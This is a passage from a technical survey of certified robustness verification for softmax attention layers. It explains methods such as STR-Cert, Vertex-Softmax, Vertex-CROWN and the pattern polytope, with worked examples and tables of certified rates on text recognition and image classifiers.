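Shao and colleagues first tested the substitution on a synthetic network with two hidden layers, a softmax, and a final layer that combines the softmax outputs into one number. As in the running example, the final layer's coefficients are fixed. They varied the number of softmax inputs from 2 to 30 and, for each size, certified 1,000 models with random final layers and random inputs, at ε = 0.1. They plot the width of the certified output interval with and without the substitution, and describe the improvement as considerable even for the larger softmax layers. The size of the improvement depends on how far the random coefficients share an offset.

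They then tested three text recognition models on six data sets. Two of the models contain softmax layers whose bounds the refinement can improve. The attention decoder processes an image with convolutional layers and recurrent units, and uses attention to select features for each character. ViTSTR is a vision transformer with five layers and about 700,000 parameters. It cuts a 20 × 100 pixel image into 80 patches and adds one token, so its attention rows have 81 weights, well beyond the range of the synthetic test. The third model, the CTC decoder, has no softmax layer in the part they certify.

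The table gives certified rates with the substitution, as percentages of the first 200 correctly classified images in each data set.

| Data set | Attention decoder, ε = 0.003 | ViTSTR, ε = 0.003 | Attention decoder, ε = 0.005 | ViTSTR, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIIT5K | 68.0 | 75.0 | 39.0 | 57.5 |
| IC13 | 82.0 | 87.0 | 52.0 | 74.5 |
| IC15 | 35.0 | 58.5 | 11.0 | 41.0 |
| SVT | 42.5 | 65.5 | 19.0 | 58.5 |
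| SVTP | 58.0 | 61.5 | 21.5 | 43.0 |
| CUTE | 73.0 | 79.5 | 33.0 | 58.0 |

The paper shows the rates without the substitution only as curves averaged over the data sets, so it gives no exact number for the gain. Shao and colleagues report that the substitution raised the certified rate on every data set for both models and that they never saw it lower the rate. These results are for whole networks, and the substitution can still loosen an individual bound, as the coefficients −1, 0 and 1 show.

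The differences between the columns also have causes other than the softmax. Shao and colleagues attribute the attention decoder's steeper decline mainly to its recurrent units, which multiply uncertain quantities at every step and accumulate error as the text gets longer. Certification took 92 seconds per image for the attention decoder and 14 seconds for ViTSTR. With the substitution in place, ViTSTR's average certified rate over the six data sets at ε = 0.003 fell with depth, from about 72% with four layers to 71% with five and 61% with six.

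## May 2026: the exact optimum when only score intervals are known

STR-Cert chooses its softmax bounds, and the weight it replaces, without using the value coefficients. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi abandoned this separation in a preprint of May 2026. They leave the softmax unrelaxed and minimise the weighted sum itself over the score box:

minimise c_1 a_1 + … + c_n a_n over all scores with ℓ_j ≤ s_j ≤ u_j

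This function is in general neither convex nor concave in the scores, so a standard convex solver is not guaranteed to find its minimum. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi show that a verifier can still find the exact minimum with little more than a sort, using a procedure they call Vertex-Softmax.

### The softmax as a ratio

Write y_j for exp(s_j), and L_j and U_j for exp(ℓ_j) and exp(u_j). Each y_j then ranges over [L_j, U_j] independently of the others, and the weighted sum becomes a ratio of two linear functions:

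R(y) = (c_1 y_1 + … + c_n y_n) / (y_1 + … + y_n)

The sum-to-one constraint is built into this ratio, because the denominator is the sum of the same exponentials used in the numerator. Adding 10 to every coefficient adds exactly 10 to R(y), so an offset common to all the values cancels without any further step.

Now fix every exponential except y_i. Let D be the sum of the others and A the sum of the others multiplied by their coefficients. The ratio is then (c_i y_i + A)/(y_i + D), and its derivative with respect to y_i is

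(c_i D − A) / (y_i + D)²

The derivative's numerator does not contain y_i, so the derivative has the same sign over the whole interval. The ratio falls as y_i grows if c_i is below A/D, the average coefficient of the other keys, and rises if c_i is above it. Either way, the ratio is lowest at one end of the interval. Starting from any minimum, one can therefore move y_1 to an end of its interval without raising the ratio, then y_2, and so on for every key. This leads to a corner of the score box that also attains the minimum.

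Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that this property of ratios is classical and cite Dinkelbach's 1967 work. The property alone does not give a practical method, since a row of 16 keys already has 65,536 corners.

### From 2^n corners to n + 1 candidates

Let ρ be the minimum. Subtracting it from the ratio gives

R(y) − ρ = ((c_1 − ρ) y_1 + … + (c_n − ρ) y_n) / (y_1 + … + y_n)

This is zero at the minimum and never negative elsewhere in the box. The denominator is always positive, so the same is true of the numerator, and the point that minimises the ratio also minimises the numerator. Each exponential appears in only one term of the numerator, so each term can be minimised separately. A term with c_j below ρ is smallest when y_j = U_j, and a term with c_j above ρ is smallest when y_j = L_j. If c_j equals ρ, the term is zero and either endpoint works.

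The verifier does not know ρ in advance, but this rule fixes the form of the solution. Once the keys are in order of increasing coefficient, the first p of them have their scores at the upper end and the rest at the lower end, for some p from 0 to n. That leaves n + 1 corners to compare. The algorithm is short:

1. Sort the keys by coefficient.
2. Subtract the largest upper score bound from all the score bounds, then take exponentials. This prevents overflow, and it scales the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.
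3. Compute running sums of U_j and c_j U_j from the start of the list, and of L_j and c_j L_j from the end.
4. Use these sums to form the n + 1 ratios, and return the smallest.

The sort takes time proportional to n log n, and the other steps take time proportional to n. To find the maximum, the verifier negates every coefficient, runs the same procedure and negates the result.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi checked the algorithm against a search through every corner. The answers differed by less than 0.0000005 for rows of 8, 12 and 16 keys. At 16 keys, the full search took 0.114 seconds and the algorithm took 0.0004 seconds.

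### The exact range in the running example

With three scores in [0, ln 2], each exponential lies in [1, 2]. The coefficients 10, 11 and 12 are already in order, so there are four candidates for the minimum.

| Scores at the upper end | Exponentials | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 33/3 = 11 |
| Key 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 43/4 = 10.75 |
| Keys 1 and 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 54/5 = 10.8 |
| All three | 2, 2, 2 | 66/6 = 11 |

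The maximum is 45/4 = 11.25, reached when the key with coefficient 12 has its highest allowed score and the other two have their lowest. Since the minimum is 10.75, the exact range over the score box is [10.75, 11.25].

The greedy rule returned [10.7, 11.3], but its lower end used the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which no score vector in the box produces. The exact range is only slightly narrower, but the difference can determine whether verification succeeds. If the rest of the network contributes at least −10.72 to the margin, the greedy rule gives a lower bound of −0.02 on the margin, while the exact minimum raises that bound to 0.03 and so proves that the margin is positive.

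All the weights in a row have the same denominator, so the ratio of two weights equals the ratio of their exponentials. A set of positive weights that sums to one therefore comes from some score vector in the box exactly when

a_j L_k ≤ a_k U_j for every pair of keys j and k

These conditions are linear in the weights, so the exact problem is a linear program, just like the one that the greedy rule solves. It has a more compact form with one extra variable r, the reciprocal of the sum of the exponentials:

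r L_j ≤ a_j ≤ r U_j for every key j, and a_1 + … + a_n = 1

The four-step method of 2020 also multiplied each exponential by a reciprocal r. Using the same r for all the weights did not help, because the method did not require the weights to sum to one. With that constraint, sharing r makes the bound exact. For example, at r = 1/4 each weight lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Giving as much weight as possible to the key with the lowest value produces weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which is the true worst case.

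### Longer rows

The advantage over the greedy rule is larger in long rows. The table includes the row of 81 keys from the previous section, with scores in [0, ln 2] and coefficients spaced evenly from 10 to 12.

| Value coefficients | Independent weights | Weight intervals with the constraint | Exact over the score box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12 | [6.6, 16.5] | [10.7, 11.3] | [10.75, 11.25] |
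| −1, 0, 1 | [−0.3, 0.3] | [−0.3, 0.3] | [−0.25, 0.25] |
| 81 values from 10 to 12 | [5.53, 21.73] | [10.67, 11.33] | [10.83, 11.17] |

With 81 keys, the exact range is only about half as wide as the greedy one. The interval for a single weight runs from 1/161, when all the other scores are high, to 1/41, when they are all low, so its ends differ by a factor of nearly four. The greedy rule combines weights near both ends in one solution. In any real row, the other scores cannot be high for one weight and low for another, so two weights can differ by at most a factor of two.

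The constraint had previously given no improvement for the row with coefficients −1, 0 and 1. The exact range for that row is narrower because its calculation also uses the limits on the ratios between weights.

### Earlier uses in fuzzy control and statistics

The reduction to n + 1 candidates is older than the paper by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, who present it, together with its use in attention verification, as their contribution. Wu and Mendel (2019), in *Recommendations on Designing Practical Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Systems*, describe controllers that average the outputs of several rules, weighting each rule by how well its condition holds. In an interval type-2 system, each weight is known only within an interval, so the range of the controller's output is the range of R(y) over a box.

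The algorithm that Wu and Mendel recommend sorts the rule outputs, starts with every weight at its lower end and raises the weights one at a time until the average is no greater than the next output. In the running example, it would stop after one step, because the average is then 10.75 and the next coefficient is 11. Raising a weight pulls the average towards that key's coefficient, and the remaining coefficients are all at least as large as the average, so no later step can lower it. *Type-2 fuzzy reliability redundancy allocation problem and its solution* (2020) lists a variant that avoids a full sweep. To find the minimum, it starts about 42% of the way down the sorted list and then jumps to the position that the resulting average implies.

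Statisticians have also solved this problem. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) studies estimates that average outcomes with unequal weights, where each weight may be wrong by a factor of up to Λ in either direction. The estimate is most extreme when the weights are multiplied by Λ for outcomes on one side of a threshold and by 1/Λ for outcomes on the other. The paper also uses the standard Charnes–Cooper transformation to turn the ratio into a linear program. The same transformation introduces the extra variable r in the attention problem.

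Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi cite none of this work. Their proof is correct without it, but the earlier algorithms show that the optimisation is well tested. The early stopping rule would also work for attention without changes.

### What the optimality result covers

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can give a tighter lower bound from the same information. Any such method receives only the value coefficients and the score intervals, and its bound is sound only if it does not exceed the weighted sum at any score vector in the box. The minimiser is one of those vectors, so the bound cannot exceed the exact minimum. This holds for every set of coefficients and intervals.

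The result applies only to fixed coefficients and independent score intervals. Take the earlier example of two keys that share the score 3 + e, with e between −1 and 1. DeepT computes both weights as exactly 1/2, so with coefficients 0 and 1 it returns 0.5. If all that is known is that each score lies in [2, 4], the exact range is [0.119, 0.881]. A method that approximates the softmax can therefore give a much better bound than Vertex-Softmax if it tracks how the scores vary together. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* computes ranges for the score differences for this reason.

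When the value coefficients vary with the input, a verifier replaces them with their lower bounds, and the optimality result does not measure how much this loosens the final bound.

### Vertex-CROWN and the hybrid

Vertex-Softmax handles one attention row, so a verifier has to supply the intervals and the coefficients and combine the results. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi call their version Vertex-CROWN. If only a linear classifier follows the attention layer, it works like this:

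1. CROWN computes an interval for every attention score over all the permitted inputs.
2. The verifier expresses the margin as a constant plus a weighted sum for each attention row, and computes a lower bound on every value coefficient.
3. Vertex-Softmax minimises each row separately.
4. The verifier adds the minima to the constant.

More layers usually follow the attention layer, so CROWN works backwards from the margin to the attention layer's output and gives a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of that output. Multiplying the bound's coefficients by the head's output matrix and then by the value vectors gives the value coefficients. These differ for each wrong class, head and query, so a ten-class model with 4 heads and 16 tokens has 9 × 4 × 16 = 576 row problems per image.

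Each part of this calculation uses its own worst case. The lower bound on one value coefficient may rely on a pixel being dark, while the bound on another relies on the same pixel being bright. The worst-case scores in each row are chosen independently of the other rows. The residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, also has a separate bound. There may be no single image that produces all these extremes at once.

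Plain CROWN keeps some of those connections, because it carries linear functions of the input through the whole network, but it relaxes the softmax. Either method can therefore give the tighter bound. The hybrid computes both bounds for every wrong class and keeps the larger, which is sound because both are lower bounds on the same margin. It can prove robustness where each method fails alone. Suppose CROWN gives lower bounds of 0.2 and −0.3 on the margins for the two wrong classes, and Vertex-CROWN gives −0.1 and 0.1. Neither method rules out both classes, but the hybrid does, because its bounds are 0.2 and 0.1.

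### Tests on synthetic rows

The first comparison uses generated attention rows with 4 to 128 keys and a perturbation of 0.02. For each row length, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi ran 600 trials and compared Vertex-Softmax with the LSE bounds of Wei and colleagues. They also attacked each instance and measured the gap between the lowest margin they found and the certified lower bound.

| Keys | Mean lower bound, LSE | Mean lower bound, Vertex-Softmax | Gap, LSE | Gap, Vertex-Softmax |
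|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.270 | −0.202 | 0.525 | 0.456 |
| 16 | −0.539 | −0.428 | 0.632 | 0.521 |
| 32 | −0.587 | −0.466 | 0.653 | 0.532 |
| 128 | −0.667 | −0.532 | 0.677 | 0.543 |

Vertex-Softmax closed 13% of the gap at 4 keys and 20% at 128. Because it does not relax the softmax over the score box, the rest of the gap must come from the score intervals, the value bounds or attacks that missed the true worst case. Few proofs succeeded with either method. Vertex-Softmax raised the certified rate from 12.8% to 18.0% at 4 keys, but the rate was zero for both methods at 32 keys and above.

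This test doesn't show how much the exact solution improves on good softmax bounds that already use the sum-to-one constraint. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe the LSE baseline as convex softmax bounds that are combined with the coefficients afterwards, which suggests that it omits the constraint. In the running example, adding the constraint to the LSE bounds brought them within 0.001 of the exact range.

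They also report that Vertex-Softmax ran 3 to 24 times faster than the LSE method. Their timings support the factor of 24, at 128 keys, but at 8 keys Vertex-Softmax was only 2.2 times faster.

GaLileo had to be reimplemented for the comparison and was tested on rows of up to 16 keys. At 16 keys, its mean lower bound was −0.460, between the LSE bounds and Vertex-Softmax, and it took 19 seconds instead of 0.03. If the new implementation follows GaLileo's printed formula, which is unsound for three or more keys, some of its bounds may be higher than a valid method would give. Even so, Vertex-Softmax had a higher mean lower bound at every length tested.

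### Image classifiers with one attention layer

The largest improvements were on small MNIST classifiers. Each model cuts an image into 16 or 49 patches, treats them as tokens and applies an attention layer followed by a linear classifier. The binary models distinguish zeros from ones. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified images that were certified, with the mean certified margin in brackets.

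| Model | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8 (1.9) | 91.6 (4.6) |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3 (−8.3) | 77.8 (2.4) |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2 (−74.5) | 26.0 (−2.1) |
| Binary, 49 tokens | 0.02 | 84.0 (3.8) | 97.2 (6.5) |
| Binary, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5 (−3.4) | 92.5 (4.9) |
| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3 (−8.9) | 12.9 (−2.9) |
| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1 (−30.8) | 1.2 (−7.4) |

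The margins in brackets show why the certified rates diverge. On the binary model with 16 tokens, CROWN's mean margin falls from 1.9 to −74.5 as ε grows from 0.02 to 0.05, while Vertex-CROWN's falls only to −2.1. The sum-to-one constraint probably explains most of this difference. When a verifier relaxes the softmax step by step, the total weight it allows can grow exponentially with the width of the score intervals. Vertex-Softmax returns a weighted average of the value coefficients, so its bound for a row can't fall below the smallest coefficient, however wide the intervals are.

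The experiments do not separate the effect of the constraint from that of exact optimisation. Testing a verifier with the same score intervals and value bounds, but with the greedy rule in place of Vertex-Softmax, would have shown how much exact optimisation adds. In the running example, the constraint alone reduces the width of the range from 9.9 to 0.6, and exact optimisation reduces it further to 0.5.

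The results also average only a few training runs, three for 16 tokens and two for 49. At ε = 0.03, resampling the runs gives an increase in the certified rate of 39 to 67 percentage points for 16 tokens and 33 to 59 for 49. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi present these ranges as descriptive checks, since two or three runs are too few for a significance test.

### Adding a residual connection and further layers

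A second group of models adds a residual connection and a small multilayer perceptron after the attention layer, as in an ordinary transformer block. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared CROWN with the hybrid on these models, using the first 100 test images for each of five training runs and counting misclassified images as uncertified. The two models for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, have token vectors of 32 and 16 numbers.

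| Data and model | ε | CROWN | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 32 numbers, 4 heads | 0.01 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 32 numbers, 4 heads | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 32 numbers, 4 heads | 0.03 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 16 numbers, 2 heads | 0.02 | 9.6 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 0.005 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

These rates are low partly because the models are weak. The larger Fashion-MNIST model is about 71% accurate and the CIFAR-10 model about 35%, so no verifier could certify much more than those shares of inputs.

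At ε = 0.02, the larger Fashion-MNIST model's rate of 14.0% corresponds to 70 of 500 images. Vertex-CROWN alone certified all 70, so combining it with CROWN added no proofs there. The combination matters at smaller perturbations, where CROWN's bound is often at least as good. At ε = 0.01, the hybrid improved on CROWN's lower bound for only 31% of correctly classified images, compared with 99.7% at ε = 0.02. This fits how the methods differ. CROWN's softmax relaxation is already accurate when the score intervals are narrow, so its links between different parts of the network matter more there, but the relaxation becomes the main problem as the intervals widen.

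All these models have a single block and no layer normalisation, which most transformers use to rescale each token's vector. In a deep network, loose bounds from one block widen the score intervals in the next. The experiments don't show whether this would make exact optimisation more useful or make the intervals so wide that even the exact minimum is too loose to prove anything.

### Comparisons with α-CROWN and branch-and-bound

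CROWN sets the slopes of its linear functions by simple rules. A stronger version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to improve the bound it is computing. Branch-and-bound splits the set of permitted inputs into smaller pieces and verifies each separately, which is slower but can recover dependence that a single bound misses. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested both on selected small attention blocks and gave branch-and-bound 600 seconds per instance. The table shows certified rates in per cent, and a dash marks combinations with no reported result.

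| Block and ε | CROWN | α-CROWN | Vertex-CROWN | Branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 keys, 16 numbers per token, 0.03 | – | 74.2 | 74.2 | – |
| 4 keys, 16 numbers per token, 0.05 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| 4 keys, 32 numbers per token, 0.03 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 29.2 |
| 6 keys, 16 numbers per token, 0.03 | – | 58.3 | 59.1 | – |
| Residual block, 0.03 | 31.3 | 41.0 | 33.7 | – |
| Residual block, 0.05 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 16.3 | – |

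The two rows that include branch-and-bound are based on 24 trials each, so the difference between 62.5% and 50.0% is three trials. The paired results are somewhat more convincing, because Vertex-CROWN had the higher lower bound in 21 of the 24 trials in one setting and 23 in the other. Branch-and-bound is complete if it has enough time, so its result reflects the time limit. It ended without a decision in 10 trials in one setting and 15 in the other, and failed with an error in two more in each.

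On the residual block at ε = 0.03, α-CROWN gives a much tighter mean lower bound than Vertex-CROWN, −0.46 against −2.63. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi explain that adjusting the slopes can help more on that block. At ε = 0.05, Vertex-CROWN gives the tighter bound, as the softmax relaxation loosens the bounds more.

A user can run both α-CROWN and Vertex-CROWN and keep the larger bound, which is also sound. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi don't report this combination, but they do report paired results for the two methods. With 4 keys, 16 numbers per token and ε = 0.05, Vertex-CROWN certified 15 trials and α-CROWN certified one that Vertex-CROWN missed, so accepting a proof from either method would have certified 16.

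### Running time and rounding

Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial on these small blocks. α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch-and-bound averaged 268 and 395 seconds in its two settings. On an MNIST model with a full block, including a residual connection and a perceptron, plain CROWN was faster than the hybrid, taking 0.11 seconds per image compared with 1.13. The hybrid raised the certified rate at ε = 0.02 from 10.2% to 14.3%.

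Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi estimated, by scaling up a smaller benchmark, that sorting and comparing the candidates takes about 0.0002 seconds of that time. Computing the score intervals, the value bounds and the linear bounds for the later layers takes 1.01 seconds, so a faster solver for the softmax problem would save almost no time.

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the experiments used ordinary floating-point numbers, so rounding could turn a slightly negative margin into a positive one. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe a version that rounds every step in the safe direction, and found no violations when they checked the softmax solver on 361 score boxes. They also found no certified margins between 0 and 0.0001 on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.02, so rounding is unlikely to have changed those results. However, the certificates are not rigorous for the whole computation.

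### The looseness that remains

To find where the remaining error arises, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built very small instances with two-dimensional inputs, where a dense grid of inputs can approximate the true worst case but not prove it. They used a perturbation of 0.2 and averaged the gaps over several random instances.

For one attention row, replacing the LSE bounds with the exact minimum raised the lower bound by 0.048 and left a gap of 0.205. Treating the scores as independent accounted for 0.048 of the remaining gap, and replacing the values with their lower bounds accounted for the other 0.157. Exact optimisation therefore removed about a fifth of the total looseness, similar to the share it removed on the synthetic rows.

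With two rows and a residual connection, the exact minimum raised the bound by 0.168 and left a gap of 0.379. Of that gap, 0.228 came from the score box and 0.151 from minimising the two rows separately. In a third test, with a ReLU layer after the attention, relaxing that layer alone produced a gap of 0.625.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that value bounds and later layers are the main remaining sources of error. In their two-row instances, though, the score box was the largest source they measured. It is also the one source that a better treatment of the softmax cannot reduce, because the information about how the scores move together is already lost when the softmax problem begins.

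## September to November 2026: the error left when scores and values move together

Suppose the query moves in a direction along which all three keys of the running example have the same component. Every score then changes by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax, so the weights stay at 1/3 and the output stays at exactly 11. If the scores all rise from 0 to ln 2, a verifier that keeps only the three score intervals must allow every combination of scores in that box. The exact output range over the box is [10.75, 11.25], and its entire width is error because the true output is constant.

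Scores can also move partly together. If 0.51 of the 0.69 range is common to all three scores, and each score also changes independently by up to 0.18, the common part cancels. The true range is then [10.94, 11.06], a quarter of the width that the box gives.

### Tracking score differences

The remedy is to keep the scores as functions of shared noise symbols, as DeepT did, and subtract them before computing bounds. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* does this with polynomials. Each query and key entry is linear in the symbols, so a score is a polynomial of degree two, which the method represents without approximation if no layer normalisation comes first. Subtracting one score from another gives another polynomial of degree two, in which the terms they share cancel.

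This is enough to prove that one key always receives the most attention. A larger score always gives a larger weight, so the proof doesn't need a bound on the softmax. For each other key, the verifier computes an upper bound on that key's score minus the leading key's score. It does this by adding the constant, the absolute values of the linear coefficients, the positive coefficients of squares (a square lies between 0 and 1) and the absolute values of the coefficients of mixed products. If every bound is negative, the proof succeeds.

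For example, the scores 1 + e_1 + 0.2e_2 and 0.5 + e_1 have the intervals [−0.2, 2.2] and [−0.5, 1.5], which overlap. Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.5 − 0.2e_2, which is at most −0.3.

In the first layer of a small trained model, this test certified as many attention rows as a strong attack had left unbroken, at all six perturbation sizes. CROWN certified about 28 percentage points fewer on average. The paper also applied the test to two first-layer heads of GPT-2 small that earlier research had grouped together because both attend to an earlier copy of a repeated name. With a perturbation of 0.0005 in each entry of the embeddings, the test proved that one head kept its top key on all 60 test prompts, but proved this for the other head on only one prompt. In deeper layers, the method estimates its linearisation error by sampling and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5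 or 2. The paper calls all its certified results sound, but sampling doesn't prove a bound on the error, so the first-layer results are more reliable.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also uses weight intervals, the sum-to-one constraint and the greedy rule to test for the top key. Its example has weights in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Without the constraint, the test fails because the first two weights could both be 0.5. With the constraint, it succeeds, but only because the three lower ends add up to one, leaving 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as the only possible weights. Exact intervals would have given these weights directly.

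If some admissible input attains each end of each weight interval, the sum-to-one constraint never tightens the bound on the difference between two weights. The worst case puts the rival at its upper end and the leader at its lower end, so the other keys' weights must sum to the remainder. The input that maximizes the rival's weight shows that the lower ends of the other keys' intervals sum to at most this remainder, and the input that minimizes the leader's weight shows that their upper ends sum to at least this remainder. The constraint therefore allows the worst case, and any improvement on exact weight intervals in this test has to come from relations between the scores.

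*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* uses shared symbols for the softmax outputs too. It subtracts the scores exactly, then approximates the remaining functions by polynomials with proven error bounds. In one test, three class scores start at 1.5, 0 and −1, and each may move independently by up to the same amount. The first class always wins if that amount is below 0.75, because its lead is 1.5 and its score can fall while the second rises. Interval arithmetic certifies the win up to 0.456, linear approximations up to 0.576 and 0.614, and the best polynomial up to 0.654.

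The closed-form weight intervals would do better than any of these, since they keep the first weight above the second up to 0.691. Comparing the scores directly extends this to the full 0.75. The test is unfavourable to the polynomials because each score has its own symbol, so there is no shared movement to preserve.

DeepT had already given a sound set-level treatment of softmax, contrary to the claim in the paper's softmax section that the literature had none. The paper's abstract and review of earlier work claim only the first sound polynomial relaxation, and credit Shi and colleagues and DeepT with sound linear ones. The paper also rejects DeepT's form of the softmax because an enclosure of the denominator can reach zero on wide score sets, but this happens only if a verifier omits the limit on the tangent point that keeps the enclosure positive.

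### The pattern polytope

Tracking score differences does not remove all the error. A token supplies both a key and a value, so perturbing it changes its score and its value coefficient together. A verifier that replaces each value coefficient with its worst case and then looks for the worst weights may pair a value with a weight that never occurs with it.

Ataei analyses this loss for a single attention head. The head's matrices are fixed, each token's vector moves within its own ball or box, and the verifier wants an upper bound on the head's output in one direction. (A lower bound follows by reversing the direction.) The simpler of two methods searches over a set called the pattern polytope, which contains all weights that satisfy three conditions:

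- each weight lies in its weight interval
- the weights add up to one
- the absolute changes from the weights at the midpoint scores add up to at most Δ/2, where Δ is the width of the widest score interval.

The last condition is sound because the softmax limits how much the weights can change when the scores change. Ataei proves the total change in the weights is at most half the difference between the largest and the smallest change in the scores. Every score lies within Δ/2 of its midpoint, so this difference is at most Δ.

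The greedy solution starts from the midpoint weights and moves attention from the keys with the lowest values to those with the highest. Each unit of attention moved uses two units of the distance limit, one at the key it leaves and one at the key it reaches. In the running example, the transfer ends at 11.3 before it reaches the limit, but in a long row the limit can stop it early. For the row of 81 keys with values from 10 to 12, the weight intervals and the sum-to-one constraint gave [10.67, 11.33]. Adding the distance limit narrows this to [10.74, 11.26], which removes nearly half of the excess width over the exact range of [10.83, 11.17].

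Ataei bounds this method's gap by Δ times half the range of the values, regardless of the number of keys. The proof compares the greedy weights with the true weights at an input where every value is at its highest. Both sets of weights lie within Δ/2 of the midpoint weights, so they differ by at most Δ in total. Measuring the values from the middle of their range, as before, then gives the bound.

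A stronger bound holds if one key's score exceeds all the others by a fixed margin on the whole input set, because the gap then shrinks exponentially with the margin. With 20 keys and a margin of 10, the gap is at most 0.0035 times half the range of the values. Trained heads seldom meet this condition. Ataei tested 6,480 cases on GPT-2 small and found a provably dominant key in two of them.

### Two keys that defeat every interval method

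The width Δ is roughly proportional to the size ε of the perturbation, so the gap bound is too. Ataei calls such a method first-order. The output also moves in proportion to ε, so a first-order method can overestimate the movement by the same fraction however small the perturbation becomes. A second-order method has a gap proportional to ε², so its relative error approaches zero as ε does.

A row with two keys shows that the first-order gap exists. The example follows Ataei's construction, but with 1 added to both values, which adds exactly 1 to the output because the weights sum to one. The query and the second key are fixed, and the second key has score 0 and value 0. The first key depends on a number x between −0.2 and 0.2, with score x/2 and value 1 − 2x, so its value falls as its score rises.

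The output is the first weight times 1 − 2x. It is largest at x = −0.2, where a weight of 0.475 times a value of 1.4 gives 0.665. The pattern polytope returns 0.735 because it combines the value 1.4 with the largest weight in the interval, 0.525, although no single x gives both. The output ranges from 0.315 to 0.665, so the gap of 0.07 is 20% of the range. With a perturbation one tenth the size, the gap falls to 0.0052 but is still 15% of the range.

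Using the same intervals more cleverly cannot tighten the bound. Suppose the first key varies in a square instead, with its score depending on one coordinate and its value on the other. The score interval and the range of the value are the same as before, but one input now has value 1.4 and weight 0.525, so the true maximum is 0.735. A method that uses only the intervals cannot distinguish the two cases, so to be sound it must return at least 0.735 for both. This also applies to the exact optimum over a score box, which a verifier finds by comparing n + 1 candidates. A tighter bound requires information on how scores and values vary together.

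### How normalisation redistributes misplaced attention

Ataei's second method keeps that information, but it still has to relax the softmax. Let t_j be the logarithm of weight a_j, which equals the score s_j minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The true weights satisfy a_j = exp(t_j). A convex relaxation can impose a_j ≥ exp(t_j) exactly, because the region above the exponential curve is convex, but it has to use the chord as the upper bound. The solver can therefore return weights above the curve, as long as they are no higher than the chord and add up to one.

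Let d_j be the excess a_j − exp(t_j), which is never negative, and let Z be the sum of the exp(t_j). The weights sum to one, so the excesses sum to 1 − Z. The softmax of the relaxed scores gives the genuine weights exp(t_j)/Z. Write m for the average of the value coefficients under those genuine weights. The relaxed output is then

Zm + d_1 c_1 + … + d_n c_n

Subtracting the genuine output m, and replacing 1 − Z by the sum of the excesses, leaves

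d_1 (c_1 − m) + … + d_n (c_n − m)

Ataei calls this the sandwich identity. When the solver adds attention to one key, it must take that attention from all the keys in proportion to their genuine weights. For each unit of attention moved, the output gains that key's value and loses the weighted average value, so only keys with above-average values can raise an upper bound.

In the running example, if the genuine weights are all 1/3, the average is 11. If the solver adds an excess of 0.03 to the key with value 12, the weights become 0.323, 0.323 and 0.353, and the output rises to 11.03. The same excess on the key with value 11 leaves the output at 11. On the key with value 10, it lowers the output to 10.97, so a solver maximizing the output would not put it there.

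The excess is at most the distance between the curve and the chord. When a weight lies in [0.2, 0.5], that distance is at most 0.034. For narrow intervals it is close to the weight times w²/8, where w is the width of the interval for t_j. Since w is proportional to ε, the error from relaxing the softmax is second-order in ε, and the first-order gap comes from treating weights and values separately.

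The identity also gives a measure of slack that a verifier can compute in advance. The measure takes the largest excess each key's chord allows and weights it by how far that key's value can exceed the output. On GPT-2 small, this value-weighted slack had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the gap, compared with 0.76 for the unweighted slack. The difference comes from heads with concentrated attention, where most of the slack belongs to keys with small weights and low values and does not widen the gap.

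### A relaxation that couples weights and values

The two-key output is a(1 − 2x), or a − 2ax, where a is the first weight. The product ax is the difficult part. A moment relaxation gives this product its own variable P and restricts P by its relation to a and x. It collects 1, x and a in a vector and forms the matrix of all their products. For an actual input, this matrix has rank one and is positive semidefinite, which means that multiplying it by the same vector on both sides never gives a negative result. Solvers can handle positive semidefiniteness efficiently but not the rank condition, so the relaxation drops the rank condition.

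That property alone keeps P near the product of a and x. The error is at most the spread of a times the spread of x, just as the covariance of two random quantities is at most the product of their standard deviations. In the example, the weight a lies within 0.025 of 0.5 and x within 0.2 of zero, so P is off by at most 0.005 and the output by at most 0.01. With a perturbation one tenth the size, both spreads shrink tenfold and the maximum error shrinks a hundredfold.

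For a full head, the vector contains all the token perturbations and all the weights. The matrix also has entries for the products of query and key perturbations, so every score is a linear function of the matrix entries. The exponential and the chord connect the scores to the weights. In the two-key example, this rules out the weight 0.525 at x = −0.2. Ataei solved the relaxation for that example and obtained the true worst case to within the solver's precision.

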